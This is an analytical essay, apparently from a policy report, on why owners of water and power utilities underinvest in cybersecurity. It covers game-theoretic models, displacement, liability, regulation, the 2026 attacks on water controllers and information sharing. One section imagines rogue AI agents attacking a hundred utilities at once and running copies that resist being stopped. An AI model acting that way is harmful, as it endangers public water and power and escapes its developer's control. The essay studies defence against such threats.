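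Real neighbours also differ in size and wealth. A city utility might be able to protect itself for 170, while a small town's utility would have to pay 210. The city invests regardless of what the town does, and the town never invests. The city still expects to lose 100 to breaches that spread from the town. If the town did invest, it would be 10 worse off and the city 100 better off, so the city would gain by paying part of the town's bill. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to participants who differ in such ways and works out when a change by some of them leads the rest to follow.

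A rule that made the town pay for damage spreading from its network would also work in principle. In the model with two identical utilities, each would then invest at any cost below (p + q)L, or 300. But someone would have to prove where the breach began, and that can be slow. Investigators of the Lockerbie bombing needed many months of forensic work to identify the bag that held the bomb and trace its route. Insurance does not usually solve the problem either, because an insurer pays for its own client's losses, whoever caused them.

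An owner may also spend too little because L includes only its own losses. When Colonial Pipeline shut down in 2021, drivers who could not buy petrol bore part of the loss. If a breach costs a utility 1000 and its customers another 4000, protection that removes a 20 percent risk is worth 1000 to everyone together, but the utility would spend at most 200 on it. This gap does not depend on connections between computers, so it affects even a waterworks with no links to any other utility. It is probably the main reason that owners of isolated systems spend too little.

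### Larger networks

Adding more airlines barely changes the result, because a bomb can explode only once. With the same figures for p, q and L, an airline would still pay up to about 181 for screening if nine others did not screen luggage. A computer virus, however, can infect every machine it reaches. For a network of n computers, Kunreuther and Heal calculated the expected loss from unprotected neighbours as [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹]L. An owner would therefore pay at most pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ for protection when nobody else has it, which is 180 with two owners, about 77 with ten and about 1 with fifty.

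But if the other 49 owners are all protected, the fiftieth will still pay up to 200. With the same technology and costs, a large network can be secure or insecure depending on what its members expect the others to do.

These figures assume the worst case, in which a breach can spread anywhere. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with a fire in a block of flats, which normally damages only the same floor and those nearby. A resident therefore has fewer neighbours to worry about and more reason to fit a sprinkler. Barriers between utilities' networks have the same effect. The isolation that CISA asked operators to plan for in May 2026 should bring q close to zero while it lasts. Nobody has measured p and q for connected utilities, and Kunreuther and Heal ended by calling for empirical research on why some organisations invest and others do not. The model explains how underprotection can arise,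 but it cannot show how large the shortfall is.

### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

Owners usually have to decide how much protection to provide, rather than whether to provide any. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) lets each owner choose a level of effort and compares three ways those efforts could combine, which Jack Hirshleifer had distinguished in 1983. Security may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort (the weakest link) or on the largest (the best shot). For example, a city's defence may depend on the total work put into its wall, on the wall's lowest point or, if the city has several walls, on the highest one.

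When security depends on the sum of all owners' efforts, each owner keeps working until one more unit of effort costs as much as the extra security is worth to that owner. In Varian's simple version, the owner with the highest ratio of benefit to cost therefore does all the work and the others free ride. The total is too low because that owner ignores the benefit to everyone else. The result is the same in the best-shot case, where security depends only on the greatest single effort. In the weakest-link case, where it depends on the smallest, an owner gains nothing by doing more than the least careful owner, so the owner with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all.

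A group of utilities that trust each other's computers is close to a weakest-link system, since an intruder needs to get past only the worst-protected member. Reserve generation on a shared electricity grid is closer to total effort, because spare megawatts add up regardless of which company supplies them. Analysing new malware and finding and disabling the server that controls it are mostly best-shot tasks, because once one capable team has succeeded, the others gain little by repeating the work. A waterworks with its own wells and no outside connections fits none of these cases, because its security depends almost entirely on its own effort.

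Varian was thinking of computer systems and their teams of programmers and administrators, and he noted that many systems mix the three cases. For example, an electricity company can depend on its neighbours' reserve power during a cold spell, but it also depends on their password security at all times.

The number of owners also matters if their costs differ. As a system gains owners, it becomes more likely to include one who can supply protection very cheaply and one for whom protection is very expensive. The first makes a total-effort system more reliable, while the second makes a weakest-link system less reliable. But if the owners in a weakest-link system are identical, and they settle on the best of the stable outcomes, they choose the level of effort that is best for the group. The problem in such a system is the difference between owners, so extra money would help them all if it went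 to the weakest utility but would do nothing for the others' security if it went to the strongest.

### Displacement

One owner's protection can help its neighbours, leave them unaffected or harm them. Kunreuther and Heal illustrate the harm with a burglar who picks one of ten identical houses at random, so that each has a 1 in 10 chance of being robbed. If one household puts up a sign advertising its alarm, the burglar avoids that house and the chance for each of the others rises to 1 in 9. Economists who study terrorism call this transference, and criminologists call it displacement.

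The standard example is the metal detector. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that hijackings fell sharply in the three years after airports in the United States and elsewhere installed detectors in January 1973, while kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose. The kidnappings of that decade caused more casualties than the hijackings had. Attackers also found ways around the detectors, such as plastic guns and bottles of liquid that they claimed would burn. When the United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985, attacks on embassy grounds became less common, but attacks on diplomats elsewhere increased.

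The hostage figures come from comparing the years before and after 1973, so other causes may explain part of the rise in kidnapping. It is still plausible that groups switched from hijacking to kidnapping, since both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity.

If protection pushes attackers elsewhere, owners acting separately may spend too much on it. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global terrorism*, concluded that a country with interests only at home will deter too much, because it ignores the threat it deflects onto others. If its people and property are also at risk abroad, it will deter too little. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, noted that businesses can also work at cross-purposes when each tries to deflect an attack. *Games and Terrorism*, a survey by Sandler and Siqueira (2008), reports that a central authority generally allocates protection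 better than separate targets do. The authority may leave some targets undefended because resources are scarce and the expected losses at those targets are small.

This result is compatible with the claim that owners protect too little, because the two assume different attackers. One owner's protection helps the others when an attacker spreads through the connections between them, but harms them when an attacker is choosing among separate targets. Utilities face both kinds of attack. A town that visibly improves its security may divert a ransomware gang to the next town, while also preventing the gang from getting there through a contractor the towns share. No study of infrastructure has established which effect is larger. But the chance to divert attackers gives an owner no reason to consider its customers' losses, so even an owner eager to do so may spend less on protection than its customers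 would want.

### Who pays for pursuit

Economists of terrorism call arrests, raids, intelligence work and the destruction of an attacker's resources "proactive measures", which correspond closely to interdiction. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe these measures as a public good when the same group targets several countries. One country's benefit from the reduced threat does not diminish another's, and no country can be excluded. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work to others.

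Companies have even less reason to pursue attackers than to protect themselves. Suppose a gang costs each of a hundred utilities 20 a year, and shutting it down would cost 500. Together, the utilities would save 2000 in the first year. But a utility acting alone would spend 500 to save 20, so it would do better to wait for somebody else to act. If it bought a new firewall instead, it would keep most of the benefit. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, found the same bias among governments, which tend to choose defence over proactive measures even though this leaves them all worse off.

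A national government can solve free riding among its own utilities because it taxes everyone it protects. It cannot tax the other countries that benefit when it pursues an international gang, so pursuit may still receive too little money. Leaving pursuit to states reduces the number of potential free riders from thousands of companies to a few dozen capable governments, but does not end free riding.

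Pursuit can be cheaper than defence in the long run. Sandler and Siqueira point out in their 2008 survey that many proactive measures against a common threat need to be taken only once, whereas defence has to continue for as long as the threat lasts. It is therefore more wasteful for each target to keep paying for guards while nobody removes the attacker.

Leaving pursuit to whoever is willing to pay for it is also dangerous. After American aircraft bombed Libya in April 1986, in response to a bombing in West Berlin, terrorist attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for three months, then returned to their earlier average within about a year. Britain became a target partly because some of the aircraft had flown from British bases. A company that struck back at a foreign gang might likewise provoke retaliation against others that had no say in the decision. Private companies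 will probably do too little pursuit because they can free ride on each other's efforts, and some of what they do will probably be reckless because others may suffer the retaliation. Both problems are reasons to have a public authority decide when to pursue attackers.

Neither reason makes private pursuit impossible. In a best-shot task, the participant that stands to gain the most relative to its costs may act alone. A very large company could lose so much to one gang that removing the gang would be worth the whole expense, even if every other victim benefited for free.

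### Car owners, police and LoJack

The best measurements of such shared benefits come from car theft. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. The owner buys it, and if someone steals the car, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal to pursue the thief. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has one.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied what happened to theft in American cities after the arrival of LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had LoJack, so installing it could not make a car less likely to be stolen than the one parked beside it. Any fall in thefts would benefit car owners in general. Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply, with no appreciable change in other crimes. They estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefit to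 society of one more device was as much as fifteen times its cost.

Buyers received less than a tenth of that benefit, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper. In central cities, every three devices prevented about one theft a year. The police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60 percent overall. The average loss was about $1,000 instead of $4,000, and arrests were three times as common. In Los Angeles, the device led police to 53 "chop shops", where thieves took cars apart to sell the pieces. An owner with theft insurance gained little from any of this, and insurers' discounts were far too small to make up the difference. The study concluded that a free market would supply far too few of the devices.

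Ford later installed LoJack free of charge in certain new models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised this, so thieves knew which models to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurance records from 1999 to 2004 to compare thefts before and after the change. The risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by about 22 a year, which offset 18 percent of the reduction. He found no clear sign that thieves had switched to other models, and total thefts still fell.

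The same device protected people without it in the United States, where thieves could not see who had it, but put some of them at greater risk in Mexico, where thieves could. Gonzalez-Navarro also suggested giving responsibility for highly mobile crimes to higher levels of government, because a state police force has little reason to worry about thieves it has driven into another state. That argument is stronger for computer crime, where moving to another target may take seconds.

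The division of work in Mexico was unusual in that LoJack's managers kept control of much of the tracking, because they did not trust the police to run it well. They still needed the police to recover cars, since nobody else could legally repossess stolen property. A utility that records an intruder's movements in detail is in much the same position as a car owner with LoJack. It pays for the records, the police may use them to catch the gang responsible, and most of the benefit goes to the gang's other potential victims.

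### Attackers that can try every target

These theories mostly assume an attacker with limited time, people or money. A burglar who can rob only one house in a night will tend to avoid a house with an alarm and rob a neighbour's instead. An AI agent could try to break into a hundred utilities at once for little more than the cost of the computing power. Better security in one town would then not divert the agent to the next town, because it would already be attacking both.

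Protection would still divert some attacks to neighbouring owners, because computing power costs money, the most capable models need a lot of it, and a criminal who breaks into fifty utilities may have time to negotiate only a few ransoms. An agent blocked on one route may also look for another. But where attempts are cheap enough, an owner's protection does its neighbours less harm, which weakens the argument that separate owners will spend too much on visible defences.

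Weak targets matter more against an agent that can try many utilities than against a human gang, which would also prefer a weak utility but might never find it. Suppose an agent tries a hundred utilities, with a 0.1 percent chance of breaking into each of 99 and a 20 percent chance of breaking into the other. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 28 percent chance of getting into at least one. Raising the weak utility to the standard of the others would cut that to under 10 percent, while halving the risk at all the others would only cut it to about 24 percent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because many utilities use the same equipment, and a method that works on one may work on dozens.

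Cheap attacks can also change how much effort a defender needs. In a section on adversaries, Varian compares each side's cost of effort with what it has at stake. Suppose a unit of effort costs a utility 1 percent of the value of keeping its system working, and costs an attacker 5 percent of what a successful attack would bring. The attacker gives up, and the utility needs only enough effort to deter it. If automation cuts the attacker's figure to half a percent, the utility must defend itself as hard as it can, and the attacker continues anyway. A rogue agent may have even less reason to stop, because someone else pays for its computing power.

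Two of Kunreuther and Heal's assumptions also look doubtful against a persistent agent. One is that an owner can lose L only once. If every breach causes new damage, two unprotected utilities expect to lose 300 each, while a utility that invests alone expects a total cost of 290, including the 190 it spends on protection. It will therefore invest whether or not its neighbour does. There is no longer a range of investment costs in which both outcomes are stable, because that range existed only when a breach from next door could make the owner's own protection pointless. The utility still ignores the harm it might pass on, so it will refuse to pay more than 200 even when doing so would benefit the pair.

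The other assumption is that protection stops every direct breach. If it stopped only half of them, a protected neighbour could still pass on a breach, though half as often as an unprotected one. The limits in the original example would fall from 200 and 180 to 95 and 90, and neither utility would spend 190. If attacks became more frequent, doubling both p and q, and protection still stopped every direct breach, the limits would rise to 400 and 320, and both utilities would invest. AI agents could therefore make owners more or less willing to protect themselves, depending on how well ordinary hardening works against the agents.

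The case for shared pursuit still applies to rogue agents. If an agent attacks a hundred utilities, each has reason to wait for someone else to deal with it. However, pursuing the agent once may no longer be enough, because copies of it could be running in several places. Pursuing a rogue agent should cause less backlash than pursuing a terrorist group, since the agent has no sympathisers to recruit, but disabling the machines it uses could harm other people who rely on them.

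The developer may be able to stop its own agent far more cheaply than any utility or police force could. Varian shows that when security depends on everyone's combined effort, the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply should bear the cost of a failure. Here, that would be the developer. In a weakest-link system that rule is not enough, and each participant has to be liable for falling below a set standard of care. So even if developers had to pay for the damage their agents do, connected utilities would still need to protect themselves.

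## What has made owners protect more

Governments can try to persuade owners to protect their infrastructure more, order them to, leave courts and insurers to make carelessness expensive, or supply some of the protection themselves. These approaches differ in who decides how much protection is enough and what happens to an owner that falls short.

| | Who sets the requirement | Who checks it | Who pays | What follows failure |
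|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary partnership** | The owner, often with government advice | Usually nobody outside the company | The owner | The owner's own losses, but no penalty |
| **Binding standards** | A regulator, or an industry body under its supervision | Inspectors or auditors | The owner, and usually its customers | Corrective orders or fines |
| **Liability and insurance** | Courts and insurers | The insurer before a breach, a court after one | The owner, through premiums or damages | Dearer insurance, a refused claim or a lawsuit |
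| **Direct public help** | The agency offering the help | The same agency | Taxpayers | Usually nothing |

An owner may be subject to several of these measures at once, which makes it hard to tell which one has worked. Governments have also not assigned owners to the measures at random. Owners that join a voluntary scheme may already be more careful than the rest, and those that a regulator chooses to cover may be larger and richer. If these owners suffer fewer breaches, those differences may be the reason.

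### Voluntary partnership

Politicians have been reluctant to claim the authority to impose tougher security by law, and companies have been unwilling to accept responsibility or liability for national security. Carr argued in *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (2016) that the resulting partnership lacks clear lines of accountability. Successive American presidents had called it the cornerstone of national cybersecurity, but none had defined its limits. Carr studied British and American policy documents and interviewed officials, infrastructure companies and security firms over 18 months. The company interviewees did not want to be named, and the interviews played only a supporting part in the analysis. The study is therefore better evidence of what each side expected from the other than of how well owners protected their systems.

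*Public–Private Partnerships are no silver bullet* (2009), an earlier article by Dunn-Cavelty and Suter, was less critical. They acknowledged growing doubts about partnerships but considered cooperation between the state and companies "inevitable". They suggested relying as far as possible on networks of companies that regulate themselves, with the government coordinating them and choosing incentives instead of supervising closely. They also warned that governments should be very careful about passing security to companies, because it is a core task of the state. Carr thought their work concentrated on improving partnerships and paid too little attention to the politics.

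Carr wrote in 2016 that liberal democracies had not yet found an alternative to relying on the market. Democratic governments can claim more authority if they want to, as the European Union has since done with its NIS2 directive and Australia with its step-in powers. Companies' reluctance to take responsibility for national security is harder to remove by law, and the economics in the previous section suggests this is because much of the benefit would go to others.

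CSIS found that partnerships built around a defined project did better than open-ended ones, based on interviews and a close comparison of three cases, one project and two standing partnerships. Preparations for the year 2000 computer bug were a notable success, and senior leaders' support for that work helped establish lasting cooperation in finance. But the bug was a known fault with a fixed deadline. Governments may set up projects mainly for problems that are already clear and urgent. If so, the kind of problem may explain much of the success, rather than the form of the partnership. CSIS was also judging whether cooperation worked and lasted, not whether attackers found it harder to get in.

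A defined project does at least reduce the ambiguity that Carr criticised, because the participants have to agree who will do what by when. A goal such as "take every pump controller off the public internet by March" is more specific than "improve the security of water utilities", and somebody can check whether it has been met.

### Binding standards

The cybersecurity standards for the American electricity grid have been binding for well over a decade. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes these Critical Infrastructure Protection standards with the industry, and federal energy regulators approve them. Auditors check whether utilities comply, and utilities that don't can face large fines. Utilities pay for the work but can generally recover the cost from customers.

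An audit can establish that a utility follows NERC's security standards, such as by keeping a list of its critical computers or promptly cancelling the passwords of people who leave, but it is much harder to show that the standards have prevented attacks. Cyberattacks have so rarely cut off power in the United States that outages are a poor measure. Comparing utilities that NERC covers with those it doesn't could also mislead, because the standards apply to the high-voltage grid and large power stations. Their owners tend to have more money and staff than a small town's electricity department, and might well have better security even without the standards. It would be fairer to compare sites just above and just below the size at which stricter requirements begin.

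After the attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration first required pipeline companies to report incidents and review their weaknesses, then in July ordered specific technical measures. Companies complained that some of the measures did not suit pipeline equipment. In 2022 the agency let them choose how to achieve the results it required, subject to its approval.

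The agency decided which pipelines were critical enough to cover, so the companies did not volunteer. But they had all just seen the Colonial shutdown, and many would probably have spent more on security without a directive. Comparing the years before and after 2021 would therefore mix the effect of the directives with that of the attack. Shutdowns as large as Colonial's are also too rare for a few years without one to be strong evidence that the directives worked.

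Standards may work despite these difficulties. Unlike advice, a rule can oblige an unwilling owner to act, and it can make owners of connected systems confident that the others will invest too. But the case for standards in electricity and pipelines rests more on this reasoning than on measured reductions in harm.

### Liability, insurance and certificates

Liability can make an owner pay for harm to others, but what it requires of the owner is vague, because a court decides whether the owner took reasonable care only after a breach. Insurers can set more specific requirements in advance, for example by refusing cover to a company that has no second login check on its remote-access accounts, or by charging it more.

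Liability can also apply to suppliers. According to Bloomberg's *Iranian-Linked Hacks Expose Failure to Safeguard US Water System* (2023), the Biden administration planned to make software companies legally liable if their products did not meet basic standards. Bloomberg also described an attack that November in which an Iranian-backed group searched for Israeli-made industrial controllers that were online with their default passwords, then disabled displays used to adjust water pressure. A manufacturer that makes buyers set a new password can remove this weakness for thousands of customers at once, at far lower cost than if each had to find and fix its own devices.

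The best-known claim that a security certificate reduces losses comes from Britain. The government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of protection, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The government has reported that certified organisations make far fewer cyber insurance claims than others. Much of this difference could arise because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms have a 2 percent chance of making a claim in a year and careless firms a 10 percent chance. If every careful firm gets the certificate and no careless firm does, certified firms will on average make 80 percent fewer claims even if the certificate has no effect.

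Comparing each firm's insurance claims before and after certification would be more informative. Firms that certify only because a customer demands it would be particularly useful to study, since they did not choose the scheme out of caution. The British government, for example, already requires the certificate for some contracts. Even a reliable result might not apply to a waterworks, because the scheme mainly concerns ordinary office computers and insurance claims are a poor measure of interruptions to the water supply.

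### Free scanning

CISA offers to scan a utility's internet-facing systems for free and report any weaknesses. Taxpayers pay for the service, and a utility that ignores the report faces no penalty. CISA has said organisations that sign up usually reduce their exposure.

This compares the same organisations before and after, which is more useful than comparing participants with everyone else. But a manager who asks for a scan probably already intends to fix what it finds, and some weaknesses disappear anyway when a utility replaces old equipment. A scan also counts weaknesses rather than break-ins, and the count could fall because a utility fixed twenty minor weaknesses, even if it left a serious one.

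An agency could best separate the effect of scanning from the motivation of the utilities that volunteer for it by offering the service to a large group of utilities in random order and comparing those already enrolled with those still waiting. An agency with too few staff to serve everyone at once could do this at little extra cost.

### The withdrawn water rule of 2023

The United States has about 170,000 drinking water and wastewater systems. Bloomberg counted roughly 150,000 public water systems in 2023, and 97 percent of them had minimal staff and served communities of 10,000 people or fewer. Many relied on small amounts of state or local funding, which left little money for technical expertise.

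Federal law has mostly required drinking water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their vulnerabilities, while offering smaller ones technical and financial help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents*. Wastewater has received less federal attention.

In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the sector agency for water, interpreted existing law as requiring states to examine cybersecurity in their existing inspections of drinking water systems. This would have given utilities an outside inspector without creating a new federal inspectorate. Republican officials in three states called the requirement illegal, and the EPA withdrew it after seven months. GAO reported in 2024 that the agency had not fully evaluated either its legal powers or its voluntary approach.

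The episode only partly fits Carr's argument. A federal agency did claim authority over owners, but states disputed that authority. The rule lasted too briefly for anyone to learn whether inspections would have made utilities safer.

### The attacks of 2026

On 7 April 2026, EPA (2026) and other federal agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were breaking into industrial equipment at American organisations, including water systems, and in some cases disrupting it. A larger wave began in late July. The attackers looked for internet-accessible programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. They changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment.

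FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents at utilities in at least seven states, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. The severity of the effects depended partly on whether a utility's staff could run the equipment by hand.

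When a pump failed at the treatment plant in Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, the city drew on a storage tank and asked residents to save water. Workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026). Officials in Clayton County, Georgia, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed.

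Attackers hit more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota alone. CISA later counted over 100 internet-exposed systems that hackers had targeted in July, in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The headline slightly overstates the count, because one utility may own several of the systems. CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. This is hard to reconcile with CISA's earlier alert (2026), which described boil-water notices and sustained manual operation, unless the agency uses "significant" only for much worse disruption.

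Iran is the main suspect for the July attacks, but the government did not formally blame it in the weeks afterward. A memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026). An unnamed expert told NPR that intelligence linked the activity to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. President Trump dismissed the idea that Iran had attacked Minnesota's water systems, and the FBI was still investigating in early September, according to MundoNow's *Iran Cyberattack Attempts Target U.S. Energy and Telecom Systems* (2026).

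The first remedies were to disconnect the controllers from the internet and give them proper passwords. These steps are simple, which suggests that money was not the only obstacle. Some owners may not have known that the connection existed. CISA warned that operators, suppliers or contractors had installed cellular modems that might not appear in a utility's records or routine scans. Even a utility with mature security could have had a clean scan while a pump controller remained exposed. The FBI and EPA added that contractors often set up similar networks for several customers, so an attacker who found a weakness in one could use it against the others.

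An inspector might have found such a modem by following the cables at each pumping station, but probably not by only checking that the utility had a written security policy. It is therefore unclear how many of the July attacks the 2023 rule would have prevented. The attackers targeted utilities of all sizes, presumably including some that had already been required to assess their vulnerabilities. Without a count of attacks by size, nobody can tell whether that requirement reduced the risk.

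Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because updating and securing it would cost too much. This protects the system from remote attacks, but it may be impractical for a utility whose few operators look after several distant sites.

### Two proposals for water standards

On 10 August, two Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill to give the EPA the authority it had lacked in 2023. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Would Expand EPA's Cyber Authority Over Water Systems*, the bill provides for tiered standards, federal assessments and orders to correct serious weaknesses. Smaller utilities would get more flexibility and priority for financial help. That priority matters because the extra $300 million a year the bill would authorise, divided equally, would give each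 of the country's water and wastewater systems less than $1,800.

Republicans and the water industry have long fought such standards, as Willson noted in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (2026). The industry's position now depends on who would write them. Five days before the bill appeared, the American Water Works Association asked Congress for more money and for regulation that accounted for utilities' size and complexity. It also asked Congress to consider an independent organisation that would develop minimum requirements under EPA oversight (*AWWA urges expanded U.S. cybersecurity support, measures*, 2026).

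The industry's proposal resembles the NERC arrangement in electricity. People who know the equipment would write the rules, which could avoid mistakes like the ones pipeline companies complained about in 2021. But they might set requirements that most utilities already meet. Someone would also still have to audit a very large number of small systems, which NERC does not have to do.

In August, Scripps News reported in *Cyberattacks on US water systems raise alarms, but Congress faces hurdles* that Republican resistance to new EPA powers was an obstacle to the Senate bill. Nate George, the mayor of Braham, told Scripps that small towns needed help and that anything involving information technology was expensive.

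### Public help after the cuts at CISA

Free federal help matters most to a utility that the EPA cannot compel and that cannot afford its own specialists. Since 2025, CISA has had far fewer people to provide that help. Its workforce fell from about 3,300 in January of that year to 2,389 in December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. This 28 percent fall is slightly less than the "third" that politicians usually mention, but the agency lost more people during a shutdown of its parent department in 2026. Those who left included members of its "red teams", who imitate attackers to find weaknesses, as Bhakta reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (2026).

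The effect on owners is less well documented. CISA has scaled back its assistance to infrastructure operators, McKay wrote in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026). But the House Democrats who asked GAO in August to investigate acknowledged that little was known about how the cuts had affected particular programmes and services. Staff numbers alone cannot show this. GAO would need to compare figures from before and after the cuts for how many utilities CISA scanned, visited and helped after attacks, and how long they had to wait. The July attacks do not show the effect of the cuts either, because they exploited weaknesses that had existed for years and nobody knows how many a larger CISA would have found.

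The administration has sent conflicting signals about CISA's size. Its proposed 2027 budget would cut about $700 million and 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*, and end what it considered duplication among security advisers and programmes. Yet Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said in June that he wanted to recruit about 600 people. By late November the White House reported more than 200 additions and expected over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Adding 600 people to December's total would still leave CISA about 300 short of its size in January 2025. In October the agency began a yearlong review of its capabilities, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026).

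States might take over some of the work, since the administration wants them to lead on preparedness. But David Hinchman, GAO's director for information technology and cybersecurity, said in May that the administration had not given details of this change and that the federal government's intended role had become less clear (Willson, 2026, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Threaten Water Sector, Experts Say*). In Minnesota, state technology staff did help Braham's officials understand that their pump failure was part of a wider attack.

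Volunteers also provide some help. Project Franklin, a pilot programme involving the hacking conference DEF CON and the National Rural Water Association, sends experts to rural utilities. Chris Hughes, one of two operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told NPR that talking to them had alerted him to dangers he had not considered, such as a hacker bursting a pipe by varying the water pressure. Volunteers can explain such dangers and help to fix them, but they cannot require a utility to act, and they cannot promise to return when the equipment changes.

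## How information passes between owners and agencies

When an intruder changes the settings on a town's pumps, the utility can see which machines the intruder reached and what happened to them, but usually not who is responsible or whether the same thing is happening in the next county. The FBI and the intelligence agencies may already know the attacker's servers and methods, but they can't see the utility's network, so they need its records to pursue the attacker. The utility needs warnings from the agencies to know which weaknesses to fix first.

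*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing flow in several directions that helps everyone learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated public authority. The slides concern AI developers, but the distinction applies to utilities too. American infrastructure owners have mostly relied on voluntary sharing. Congress voted in 2022 to add compulsory reporting, which has not yet begun.

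### From a utility's log to a warning

Suppose a water utility's operator sees in a pump controller's log that someone changed its password at 2.14 a.m. from an unfamiliar internet address. The operator sends the address and the time to WaterISAC, the water industry's information sharing and analysis centre. Such centres grew out of PDD-63 in 1998, and most are non-profits that serve one industry. WaterISAC's analysts remove the utility's name, check whether other members have seen the address and alert them. With the utility's permission, they also pass the report to CISA, or the utility files one itself on the agency's website.

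CISA can compare the report with others from different industries. On 9 November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form that uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, to describe what intruders did. The common terms help analysts connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* that the new form also has fewer duplicate questions. The FBI or the National Security Agency (NSA) may recognise the address from an investigation or from intelligence collected abroad. CISA then publishes a warning, the sharing centre sends it to its members, and a second utility finds the same address in its own log.

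A report can stall at any of these steps. The controller may keep no log, or nobody may read it. Many small utilities don't belong to a sharing centre. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves local governments, lost its federal funding on 30 September 2025 and turned to membership fees.

If the operator does find the login, the utility's lawyer may advise silence, because a written account of a break-in could help someone sue. Managers may also fear bad publicity. CISA can protect voluntary reports from disclosure under a programme for confidential infrastructure information (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*), but this will encourage a utility to report only if it knows about the programme and trusts it.

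Classification mostly delays information going from agencies to owners. If the NSA knows about a hostile server because it is spying on the people who run it, a public warning could reveal the spying. Officials therefore have to remove anything that reveals the source, and by the time they finish, the attacker may have changed servers. They can brief people with security clearances sooner, but few small utilities employ anyone with a clearance. GAO found in 2023 that 14 federal agencies used 11 different methods to share threat information with infrastructure owners, and it listed limits on sharing classified information among the difficulties.

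The last obstacle is a lack of staff. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence about attackers, said CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year. He said NIST had also begun adding context to only some of the software weaknesses in its public database, and he attributed both changes to smaller budgets and fewer people. A utility's report does little to help other owners if nobody at the agency has time to turn it into a warning.

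### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress tried to remove the legal obstacle with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share "cyber threat indicators" with the government or each other. An indicator is a technical detail that helps identify an attack, such as an internet address used by attackers or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The protection covers only the sharing, so customers can still sue a utility for letting an intruder in.

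The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The first lapse lasted about six weeks, until the government shutdown ended on 12 November 2025, and the second lasted a few days around the start of February 2026. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). President Trump signed it on 2 September as part of a temporary budget (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

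Members of both parties support renewing the Act for ten years. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked the renewal because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency with the same initials.

The House has put a renewal of the cyber sharing law through 2035 into its annual defence bill. The House text would also add a definition of AI to the law and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that 35 business associations, including groups for water and energy companies, asked Congress on 1 November to keep the renewal. The Senate had not begun to debate its version of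 the bill by then.

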